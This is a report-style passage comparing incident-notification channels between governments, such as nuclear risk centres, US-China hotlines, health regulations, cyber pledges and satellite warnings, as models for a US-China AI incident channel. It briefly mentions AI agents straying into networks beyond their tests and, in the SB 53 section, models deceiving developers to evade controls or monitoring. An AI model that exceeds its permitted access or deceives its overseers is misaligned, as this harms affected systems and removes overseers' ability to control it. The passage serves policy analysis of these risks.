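In 1983 a group led by the US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner (Warner had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as Navy Secretary) proposed centres that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and discuss doctrine and nuclear terrorism. The centres that Washington and Moscow created in September 1987 did much less, exchanging the notices that other agreements required. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports from the negotiations to show that insistence on this narrow role came largely from the Soviet delegation.

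One of those agreements, the 1988 accord on missile launches, required each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area of any strategic ballistic missile launched from land or from a submarine. The U.S. Department of State explains that earlier agreements covered only some launches. The 1971 agreement applied to missiles flying beyond the launching country's territory towards the other side, so a Soviet test that ended in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east, would not have required notice.

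The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. Technical staff are on duty at all hours, translate incoming messages immediately and send them to the right agencies. Staff at the two centres contact each other every two hours to test the line. Because negotiators agreed the formats beforehand, the staff don't need a minister's permission to send a routine notice. They can also send free-form messages.

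The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. It later began serving dozens of other countries and agreements. Its director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov yearly figures for 2017 to 2022, which add up as follows:

| Subject | Messages sent and received, 2017–22 |
|---|---|
| New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons | 12,892 |
| European agreements on conventional forces and observation flights | 18,726 |
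| Other nuclear, missile and chemical weapons agreements | 1,561 |
| Service and miscellaneous messages | 76 |
| Cyber security | 26 |
| Total | 33,281 |

Nearly all of this traffic is routine, so free-form warnings can make up only a tiny part of it. Many of the European messages come from friendly governments. Cyber messages, the category closest to AI incidents, averaged about four a year.

Routine exchanges survived the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. New START messages rose from 1,704 in 2021 to 2,073 in 2022. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, but both sides promised to keep exchanging launch notices, and operators continued to test the line. The centres were designed to prevent misunderstandings, and they did not stop Russia from making deliberate nuclear threats.

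The best evidence that the centres can help in a crisis is a message sent on 11 September 2001. The United States had put its forces on higher alert after the terrorist attacks, and the Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the risk reduction centre to tell Moscow about the alert and to say, "This is not directed at Russia". Russian officials could see that something was happening, and the message gave them an explanation that news reports confirmed.

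In January 1995, Norwegian scientists told Russia's Foreign Ministry in advance about a research rocket, but the information never reached the officers watching the radar. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering the warning, with their nuclear briefcases at hand, although some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching anything. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that a notice through the Russian centre would have reached the officers. That is plausible, since the centre belongs to the Defence Ministry, although Gottemoeller helped build this system as the chief American negotiator of New START. She and Zhukov acknowledge that the message counts don't show a reduction in risk, which depends on who reads the messages and how they react.

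### Washington calls, Beijing waits

The United States and China have copied most of these arrangements, with worse results. In January 1998 their defence ministries signed an agreement to consult regularly on safety at sea. The two governments agreed on a presidential hotline at about the same time, and in 2008 they added the Defense Telephone Link between the Pentagon and China's Ministry of National Defense.

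On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on the island without permission, and China held its crew for 11 days. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* quotes an account in which President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach President Jiang Zemin. Pacific Forum's *Another “hotline” with China isn’t the answer* says that China answered no calls for 24 hours, while China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* puts the delay at more than 12 hours.

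The 1998 agreement had not prevented the collision, but officers held a special meeting under it that September to discuss safe flying, even though they still disagreed about the flights themselves. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, treats the maritime consultations as a model for AI because such talks can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some practical value. The record only partly supports this. Beijing cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. By contrast, the American and Soviet navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

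The EP-3 case was not unusual. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists failed American attempts to reach Chinese officials after the accidental bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and during the Taiwan crisis of August 2022. Pacific Forum finds that the two defence ministries regularly used their telephone link for scheduled business, but apparently did not use it when the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in 2016.

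In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its Defence Ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere", according to RSIS. RSIS thinks a quick call could have prevented an unnecessary crisis, but the balloon was already down when Austin called. The best time for a message was several days earlier, before Americans spotted the balloon. China maintained that it was a civilian craft blown off course. If that was true, China could have said so in advance, when the claim would have been far more believable.

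The link has reportedly worked at least once in a real scare. According to Ruhl, American officials learned in 2020 that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming. Unlike Austin in 2023, he offered Beijing reassurance it wanted.

The US and Chinese militaries have a working group on crisis communication. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that it met on 2 and 3 November 2026 and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. A Pentagon director and a Chinese senior colonel led the delegations. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) calls this the fourth meeting. If the count starts with the first session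 in October 2020, the group has met less than once a year. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* notes that the Americans gave no details of specific agreements, although Beijing had said in September that the two sides would speed up work on a memorandum.

### Why Beijing may not answer

Chinese officials may lack permission to talk. According to China Brief, before a conversation can take place, the caller must give notice, the other side must agree to talk and staff must schedule it. Each step needs approval, and the Chinese side has 48 hours to respond. Pacific Forum adds that officers can speak only after the Communist Party's leaders have approved their talking points. Part of the problem is that the Americans call China's defence minister, who mostly conducts diplomacy because he currently has no seat on the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands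 the armed forces. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* notes that Washington itself has long avoided treating him as the American secretary's equal.

Some refusals to answer are deliberate. China Brief quotes Wang Xue of Nanjing University as writing that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve". On this view, silence or delay puts pressure on the caller.

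The most serious Chinese objection is that a hotline makes dangerous behaviour less risky for the other side. American aircraft and ships gather intelligence near China's coast. If a commander knows that a phone call can keep a collision from escalating, he may send them closer or more often. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment writes that Chinese leaders fear effective hotlines "could actually embolden perceived American military provocations". Hu Bo, who directs a maritime strategy centre at Peking University, argues that great powers use crisis management partly to restrain their rivals with little effort while keeping their own freedom of action. An Associated Press report in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard describes a related suspicion that Washington wants a hotline so it can talk its way out of the consequences of its provocations.

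The objection is logically sound, since insurance can encourage risk, but there is little public evidence that the lines of 1998 and 2008 increased American surveillance, which long predates both. The flights also continued while the lines were mostly unused. The Pentagon said in 2023 that Chinese aircraft had made nearly 300 risky or coercive intercepts of American, allied and partner aircraft in two years, according to an article published by the 315th Airlift Wing. This is an American count using American definitions, but it suggests that both sides kept taking risks during that period.

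China's record is too mixed to show that it rejects such channels in principle. Its border units have at least six lines to Indian commanders, which China Brief says are the only Chinese hotlines that work without the 48-hour procedure. Beijing exchanges missile-launch notices with Russia, and it gave Washington some advance notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Hu himself supports a line between American and Chinese regional commanders. China seems most willing to communicate when the subject is narrow, the officers are junior or the message is routine, and least willing when answering would mean discussing an American action that it thinks should not have happened.

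An American official can't easily interpret a refusal, because it can have several causes. China Brief concludes that Beijing's silence means its leaders see no immediate danger of escalation. That may often be right, but assuming it during a crisis would be risky, because silence might equally mean that nobody has yet dared to approve a reply. Fortune (2023) reports that the Biden administration tried to build contacts with Xi's political aides for times when the military lines went unanswered.

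### The missile that India launched by accident

On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile, reported to be a BrahMos and carrying no warhead, flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It damaged property but killed nobody. Pakistan's air defences had tracked the missile, so Pakistani officers knew at once that it had come from India, but they did not know that it was an accident.

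India and Pakistan have a hotline between their directors of military operations, and they exchange notices of ballistic missile tests and yearly lists of nuclear sites. A 2007 agreement obliges each to report nuclear weapons accidents immediately. But the test notices don't cover cruise missiles, and the launch of an unarmed missile was not clearly a nuclear weapons accident. India reportedly did not use the military hotline in time. Pakistan announced the incident on 10 March, and India did not publicly acknowledge it until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. According to press reports, Pakistan had prepared a retaliatory strike but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong.

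A call from India within minutes could have given Pakistan a better reason to wait than its own guess. But the Indian officers on duty might not have known what had happened, and calling would have meant admitting to an enemy that they had lost control of a missile. India's first explanation was also incomplete. In August 2022 its air force dismissed three officers, saying they had not followed standard procedures.

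India knew that its own missile had flown, and it had a working hotline, so poor evidence or missing equipment can't explain its silence. The more likely causes are embarrassment, confusion and the lack of a rule that clearly covered the case.

### When a company owns the system

Governments that use AI in weapons could apply the military precedents almost unchanged. Ruhl imagines an American autonomous system losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington telling Beijing that anything the system did next was unintended. The US military would own the machine, know it was missing and already have a line to Beijing. A US commission on AI proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings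 argues that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, which is what the 1963 hotline is for.

Most of the incidents of 2026 were different because companies owned the systems. An admiral could order his captains to stay further away from Soviet bombers, and Lehman's account suggests that this made the yearly reviews effective. A US Treasury delegation can't promise that an AI company will change how it tests its agents unless the company agrees or the law requires it. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the reasons to doubt that governments will use the proposed alerts well. The 1971 duty to make a stray weapon harmless would also be harder to meet with an AI agent, because a government can send its own soldiers to a bomb but may need a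 court order and help from a cloud company and the developer to stop an agent.

Detection times differ even more. When two ships nearly collide, both crews know immediately, and Pakistan tracked the Indian missile in flight. But the breach of Australia's Medicare portal went unnoticed for weeks, during which nobody would have had anything to report over a hotline, even one staffed day and night.

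The yearly review may therefore be a better model for AI than the hotline, because it still works when the facts emerge late. Delegates reviewing the incidents of 2026 together could have noticed that the Google and Anthropic tests had both used invented targets with real companies' names, and agreed that testers should check for this. The American and Soviet navies made similarly modest procedural changes for each other. The delegations would need to include people who run the tests.

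China's objection to hotlines applies to AI as well. Most of the known stray agents have been American. If Washington could send a prompt notice after each intrusion and expect Beijing to treat it as an accident, Chinese officials might conclude that the channel mainly protected American companies from the consequences of careless testing. Washington could answer this by pairing its notices with evidence of what the company had changed since the intrusion. It has no comparable answer on chips, because Beijing objects to the American rule itself, much as it objects to the surveillance flights.

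Some AI incidents would also move too fast for the channels that exist. In Ruhl's most alarming scenario, a third country's AI system tries to reach critical infrastructure, and Washington and Beijing have only minutes to act. A Chinese official who needs 48 hours to answer a call could not help stop it, however good the line. China's border hotlines with India are a more promising model because officers on the spot can use them without waiting for Beijing. An AI equivalent would give security engineers standing permission to exchange technical details, such as the address an agent was using, but no authority to discuss blame.

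## Incident notification in nuclear safety, public health, cyber security and space

Governments also warn each other about nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks, cyberattacks and possible satellite collisions. As with AI, civilians run much of the technology in these fields, so officials often depend on a plant manager, a doctor or an engineer for the facts. A warning can embarrass the government that sends it or cost its companies money.

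### Nuclear accidents: Chernobyl and the duty to warn

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 am on Saturday 26 April 1986. On Monday morning, radiation on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. Engineers found no leak at Forsmark, and the wind was blowing from the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow what had happened, and by most accounts Soviet officials said they knew of no accident. That evening, about 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet state media admitted the accident in a few sentences.

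The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting such releases the year before, but they made no visible difference. Five months after the explosion, its member states adopted a binding treaty, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which took effect a month later, on 27 October.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to report an accident only if three conditions hold. The accident must involve a facility or activity of the state, or of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

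The government must then "forthwith" tell the states that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA. It first reports the nature, time and place of the accident, then promptly sends further details, including the "assumed or established cause", the amount of material released and the weather forecast. Because the treaty requires only the data available at the time, a government can report before it understands what went wrong and correct its report later. Affected states can ask for more information, and the government must answer promptly as far as it reasonably can.

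The clause on companies would matter most for AI. If the United States and China adopted similar wording, the United States would have to report an intrusion by an OpenAI agent even if no government official was involved.

The treaty is weaker on enforcement. It sets no penalty for failing to notify. States can take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but the treaty lets them opt out of both, as China and the United States have done. It also doesn't define how much radiation is "significant", so a government has some freedom to decide that it doesn't have to notify other states of an accident on its territory.

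That gap mattered in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that comes from reprocessing nuclear fuel. French analysts traced it to an area between the Volga and the Urals, and a later study, based on more than 1,300 measurements, pointed to the Mayak reprocessing plant in Russia. Although outside monitoring had revealed the release, Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government ever sent a notice. The concentrations in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if the material was its own.

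### A common scale for nuclear events

The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. It gives experts in different countries a shared measure of severity. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Only Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima accident have reached level 7.

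National officials rate an event on three grounds: harm to people and the environment, loss of control over radioactive material inside the plant, and failure of the safety layers meant to prevent accidents. The third lets them rate near misses. For example, a fire at Spain's Vandellòs plant in 1989 released no radioactive material but disabled so many safety systems that it counts as level 3. An AI agent that got past most of its developer's safeguards without doing damage would be comparable.

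The scale is much less useful for deciding whether to send a warning. Japan's regulator provisionally rated Fukushima at level 4 on 12 March 2011, the day after the earthquake, then raised it to level 5 on 18 March and level 7 on 12 April. A government that waited for a reliable rating would have waited a month. Any severity scale for AI would probably have the same problem, especially while investigators are still finding affected systems.

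### Disease outbreaks: four questions and a 24-hour rule

An outbreak is harder to recognise than a reactor explosion, because the first patients may seem to have ordinary pneumonia. SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002, and China officially reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO) about three months later. WHO's member states responded in 2005 by substantially revising the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country.

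Under the regulations, a government doesn't need to know what caused an outbreak before reporting it. WHO's *Reporting events* lists four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. Countries must always report some diseases, such as smallpox. Officials can answer questions like these with incomplete evidence, which would also help with incidents involving AI agents. The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal was unusual but not very serious, so the result of a similar test for AI would have depended largely on whether the agent might do the same elsewhere.

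The 24-hour reporting period begins when a country has finished assessing the event, so a slow assessment also delays the duty to report. During the negotiations that followed COVID-19, India, New Zealand and the United States proposed a 48-hour limit on the assessment, counted from when the national contact office received the information, according to a compilation by WHO (2023). Russia and Malaysia proposed something similar. The article on notification now in force contains no such limit, although a separate annex says that countries should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. Neither the proposed period nor the current one begins when a local hospital first notices something unusual.

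Getting permission can also take time. Under the British protocol, *International Health Regulations 2005*, the national contact office seeks sign-off from the health ministry before it notifies WHO of a confirmed case of a listed disease, and it must do so within 24 hours of confirmation. If doctors strongly suspect such a disease but have no laboratory result, the office may still discuss the case with WHO. An informal conversation like this would suit an AI company and two governments still trying to work out whose agent was in a network.

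### The disputed start of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019, health officials in the Chinese city of Wuhan sent hospitals internal notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause. The notices leaked online within hours, and ProMED, an email service on which doctors share news of outbreaks, picked them up. The Wuhan health commission published a statement on 31 December. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China to verify the reports, and on 3 January China told it about 44 cases.

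Governments still disagree about whether China reported the first COVID-19 cases promptly. In a June 2020 white paper, the Chinese government said it had informed WHO and other countries in an open and timely way. WHO's early timeline seemed to support this, since it listed the cases as reported by the Wuhan health commission. In a fuller version published at the end of that month, WHO said its China office had found the statement on the commission's website. Wuhan had told the public, but China had not sent WHO a notification. The International Health Regulations also require an initial reply within 24 hours when WHO asks about an outbreak, and China seems to have taken about two days.

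The delays that followed probably mattered more. According to the Associated Press, Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before China released it to WHO. A team in Shanghai published a sequence on 11 January without official permission, which allowed other countries to begin designing tests. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. A country can meet the deadline for its first notice and still withhold the information other countries need most.

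Part of the problem was inside China. After SARS, the government had built a system for hospitals to report unusual infections directly to Beijing. The New York Times found that local officials in Wuhan had kept hospitals from using it properly, and that national officials learned of the outbreak from the leaked notices. A government can't tell other governments about an incident if its own officials are afraid to report it. The same problem would arise if a Chinese AI company hid an incident for fear of its regulator, or an American one did so for fear of its investors.

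### When reporting costs more than silence

South Africa's experience with the Omicron variant of COVID-19 shows why a government might hesitate to report an incident. Its scientists identified the variant quickly, and the country reported it to WHO on 24 November 2021. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted flights from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the restrictions were like punishing the country for its skill in sequencing viruses. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa had announced it, so the variant was already in Europe when the restrictions began.

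Such penalties discourage governments from reporting. Suppose a government loses *R* from the restrictions that follow when an event becomes known, and a further *S* if it is caught hiding the event. If the chance that others will find out anyway is *q*, the government loses *R* by reporting and *q*(*R* + *S*) on average by staying silent. It therefore loses less by reporting only if *q* is greater than *R* / (*R* + *S*).

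Suppose the restrictions would cost $100 million and being caught hiding the outbreak would cost another $50 million. The government saves money by reporting only if the chance of discovery is above two thirds. If other countries limited their restrictions to a cost of $25 million, that threshold would fall to one third. Reporting becomes more attractive if we also count the help that a government may receive afterwards and the damage that the outbreak does while officials stay silent.

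The regulations are meant to reduce *R*. According to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026), health measures must not restrict international traffic more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect people equally well. A country whose measures significantly interfere with traffic must tell WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. But WHO can't make a country lift a travel ban, and many governments ignored its advice during the Omicron episode. Under the fourth decision question, a high risk of trade or travel restrictions counts as a reason to report, although in practice it is also one of the main reasons governments keep quiet.

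Outside sources of information raise *q*. WHO can ask the government concerned to verify press reports, ProMED messages and warnings from other countries. If that government refuses to cooperate and the risk is large enough, WHO may tell other countries what it knows. WHO has said that more than 60 per cent of first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources. In 2021 an independent panel recommended letting WHO publish outbreak information immediately without a government's approval.

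In AI, security companies, cloud providers and research groups already do some of this work. For example, reviews by OpenAI and Transluce both found traces of agents on American government websites. A US–China channel has no equivalent of WHO to collect such reports and demand an answer, but the two governments could agree that either may ask about a credible report from an outside group, including one about events in the other country. The problem of penalties is harder to solve. If Washington responded to a Chinese notice by adding the company involved to a sanctions list, China would stop sending such notices for some time.

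### The cyber links between Washington and Moscow

In June 2013, President Obama and President Putin agreed on three channels for cyber incidents. The countries' technical response teams would exchange data about malicious software. The nuclear risk reduction centres, which already carried arms-control notices, would handle formal questions about incidents that worried either government. A telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

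The best-known use came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election. According to press reports, the White House used the risk reduction centres to send Moscow a message about Russian hacking connected to the election, and said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace. The Russian reply was reportedly noncommittal.

The link delivered the message, but hackers had already stolen emails from Democratic Party officials, and websites were publishing them. American officials saw no serious attack on voting systems on election day. The warning may have deterred one, or earlier warnings that Obama and his intelligence chief had given in person and by telephone may have done so, or Russia may not have planned one. Washington was also using a system designed to clear up misunderstandings to threaten a government that it believed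 was acting deliberately.

### The 2015 pledge and its hotline

The agreement that Obama and Xi reached in September 2015 was Washington's clearest attempt to change Chinese behaviour in cyberspace. Under the terms the White House published, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of business secrets by hacking to give its companies a competitive advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. Each side would give timely responses to the other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity, and ministers would meet twice a year to review the responses.

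The two governments also agreed to set up a hotline "for the escalation of issues" that came up while officials were dealing with these requests. It was mainly for complaints about slow or unhelpful answers, and neither side had to use it to report a new incident. According to the EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?*, calls would go to the US Department of Homeland Security or the Justice Department. Officials there could open an investigation, which was useful for criminal cases but gave the other side a reason to be careful about what it said.

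The new dialogue in effect replaced a working group in which the two governments had been discussing Chinese hacking. China suspended the group after the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for commercial hacking in May 2014, though the indictment may also have helped to change Chinese behaviour.

In December 2016, the Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) announced that the United States and China welcomed the hotline's launch and would continue to use it under a work plan, with routine reviews of its use. They also proposed regular exchanges of malicious internet addresses and malware samples, with feedback on whether the information had been useful. A renamed dialogue met in October 2017 and then seems to have lapsed. There is no public record of what, if anything, the two sides said over the hotline.

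### How far the intrusions fell

The main public measurement comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It examined 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. Of these break-ins, 182 affected American organisations and the rest affected organisations in 25 other countries. According to press reports at the time, the number of active break-ins fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. A Reuters report published by Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), put the fall at 90 per cent over two years.

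These figures are good evidence that something changed, but they don't directly measure compliance with the pledge. FireEye counted break-ins for any purpose, including the military spying that the pledge allowed. It saw mainly its customers' networks and those its investigators had worked on. Hackers who became stealthier would have disappeared from its count. Because FireEye counted the break-ins active each month, the number would also have fallen if companies removed intruders sooner.

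The main difficulty with crediting the pledge for the decline is timing. FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. The steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, though 13 groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan afterwards. The pledge can't have started the decline, but Chinese officials may have ordered hackers to stop while preparing for the pledge. FireEye suggested that they might simply have wanted to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. The hotline almost certainly played no part, because the governments were still setting it up when FireEye published its figures.

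American pressure fits the timing better. Kevin Mandia, who had just become FireEye's chief executive, attributed the decline to the embarrassment caused by his own firm's 2013 report on a Chinese army hacking unit, the indictment of officers from that unit, and the threat of sanctions just before the summit. He had an obvious interest in crediting the report. But the indictment came in May 2014, around when the decline began, and the Obama administration was openly preparing sanctions in the summer of 2015, when the decline accelerated.

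Changes inside China offer another explanation. Xi was reorganising the army, centralising its cyber forces and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain, a group that would have included army hackers selling stolen secrets on the side. Lawfare suggested that American evidence might have helped him by showing what hackers outside his control were doing. A notice about a Chinese company's AI agent could likewise give Beijing information that its own system had missed. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported that some former officials and experts questioned whether purely commercial theft had ever been a priority for China's central government.

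Some of the hacking also moved elsewhere. Security companies told Reuters that Chinese groups had increased their spying on Russia, Japan, South Korea and the Middle East. According to reporting quoted by China Digital Times (2016), American intelligence officials thought that much of the work had passed from the army to the intelligence agencies, which could more easily claim to be after national security secrets. National security spying is often hard to distinguish from commercial spying when the target is the design of a ship or a satellite. FireEye had the same difficulty with stolen navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses.

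The most plausible explanation combines American pressure with Xi's reforms. The pledge itself may have helped hacking stay lower for a while, since Chinese leaders now had a public promise to keep.

It did not last indefinitely. In April 2018, CNAS (2018) still found fairly limited evidence of Chinese intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement, but warned that its ambiguous terms made a breach hard to prove. By then, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, American prosecutors had charged three employees of a Chinese cybersecurity firm, Boyusec, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage. Even a conviction wouldn't have proved a breach, because the pledge covered only theft that a government conducted or knowingly supported. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the NSA said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement,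 but also that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since it was signed, according to the South China Morning Post. In 2026, Lohn said that he now heard less of the early optimism about the pledge.

If the United States and China made a similar promise about AI agents, they would need to agree in advance on what to count. The 2015 case shows that the number of intrusions a security company happens to see is a poor measure. It would be much easier to establish how many requests each side sent, how quickly the other answered and whether the answers were useful. The ministers who met under the 2015 agreement were supposed to review this, but the public summaries gave no figures.

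### The UN's list of whom to call

In May 2024 the United Nations opened a global directory in which each participating state names a diplomatic and a technical contact for serious cyber incidents. More than 100 states have joined. The UN periodically sends the contacts a test message to see whether they reply.

Participation is voluntary, and a state that receives a real question has no duty to answer it. But an out-of-date address can cause as much delay as a hostile official, and the Medicare breach showed that a public inbox can too.

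### Satellites: a complaint and a phone call

Satellite operators have an advantage over investigators of AI incidents because several countries and companies track the same objects and can often predict a close approach days in advance. Each side can check the other's warning against its own data. Usually only one satellite needs to move, but the operators have to agree on which one, because the satellites may still collide if both change course.

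In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations about Starlink, the satellite internet network run by the American company SpaceX. It said that its crewed space station had moved to avoid Starlink satellites on 1 July and 21 October that year. In the second case, it said, the satellite had been manoeuvring continuously in a way that made its path hard to predict. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which China cited, makes governments internationally responsible for their countries' space activities, including those of private companies, so the law is much stricter on satellites than on AI agents.

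The United States replied in January 2022 that its military trackers had not found a significant probability of collision in either case, and that they would have warned China's designated contact directly if they had. It also said it knew of no attempt by China to raise the matter with SpaceX or the US government before complaining to the UN. China's Foreign Ministry answered that Chinese officials had emailed the American side several times and received no reply.

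Outsiders can't tell who was right about the emails. An automatic receipt would have settled that question, which is a good reason to build one into an AI channel. A receipt alone would not have settled the argument about probability. China was protecting astronauts and may reasonably have wanted to move at a level of risk that American trackers considered too low for a warning, so each side could have followed its own procedure correctly and still thought the other negligent.

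Relations between technical staff seem to have improved since then. In October 2025 Alvin Drew, who was responsible for space sustainability at NASA, told a conference in Sydney that China's space agency had contacted NASA the previous day about a possible collision between their satellites. The Chinese agency had suggested that NASA "hold still" while it moved its own satellite. Drew said NASA had sent China such messages for years, but this was the first time China had initiated contact.

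This happened during a trade dispute and under a 2011 American law that prevents NASA from cooperating directly with China on most projects. It is only one official's account of one message, but it shows that engineers can coordinate when their political leaders are on bad terms. The message was unusually easy to send because nobody had to admit a mistake, a collision would have hurt both sides, and China could solve the problem by moving its own satellite. A runaway AI agent would also hurt both sides in some cases, but notifying another government about one would usually mean somebody had to admit a mistake.

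Coordination also depends on who owns the satellite. In December 2025 a SpaceX executive said that a satellite from a Chinese commercial launch had passed within 200 metres of a Starlink satellite, and that as far as SpaceX knew nobody had coordinated the launch with other operators. The launch company, CAS Space, replied that the close approach happened nearly 48 hours after its rocket released the satellites, when its mission was over. Even if two space agencies exchange messages, some companies in their countries may not.

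None of the arrangements in the table sets a fixed penalty for failing to send a notice, so each relies on outside evidence, embarrassment or the sender's own interest.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Deadline | Sender | Outside check | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | A release that could affect radiological safety in another state | "Forthwith" | The state with jurisdiction, even if a company runs the plant | Radiation monitors abroad | None fixed |
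| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Two of four questions answered yes, or a listed disease | 24 hours after assessment | The national contact office | WHO can use other sources and demand a reply within 24 hours | None fixed, but WHO may tell other countries |
| US–Russia cyber links, 2013 | An incident that either government considers serious | None published | Technical teams, risk reduction centres or senior officials | The victim's own evidence | None |
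| US–China cyber agreement, 2015 | A request about malicious cyber activity | A "timely" response | Law enforcement and security agencies | Victims' records and security companies | None for silence, though Washington threatened sanctions for theft |
| UN cyber directory, 2024 | Each state decides | None | Diplomatic or technical contacts | Test messages, which show only whether a contact replies | None |
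| Satellite warnings under the Outer Space Treaty, 1967, and later practice | A danger to astronauts under the treaty; a risk of collision in practice | "Immediately" for dangers to astronauts | Governments, and often operators | Tracking by several countries and companies | None fixed, though a state may owe compensation if its fault causes a collision |

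## Thresholds, domestic reporting and the handling of a notice

A government can't notify another government of an AI incident that its own companies haven't reported to it. Paul Triolo told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

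### What companies must report, and to whom

Several reporting rules already exist, but they were written for domestic or European regulators rather than for a channel between governments.

| Rule | Events covered | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm involving a frontier model, or serious deception of its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
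| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority |
| EU AI Act and its voluntary code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
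| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures, in force since November 2025 | Incidents graded "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial internet regulator |

The dates for the two American laws come from two alerts by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

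The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, theft of the weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The only kind of incident that doesn't require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the revised RAISE Act, uses the same definition.

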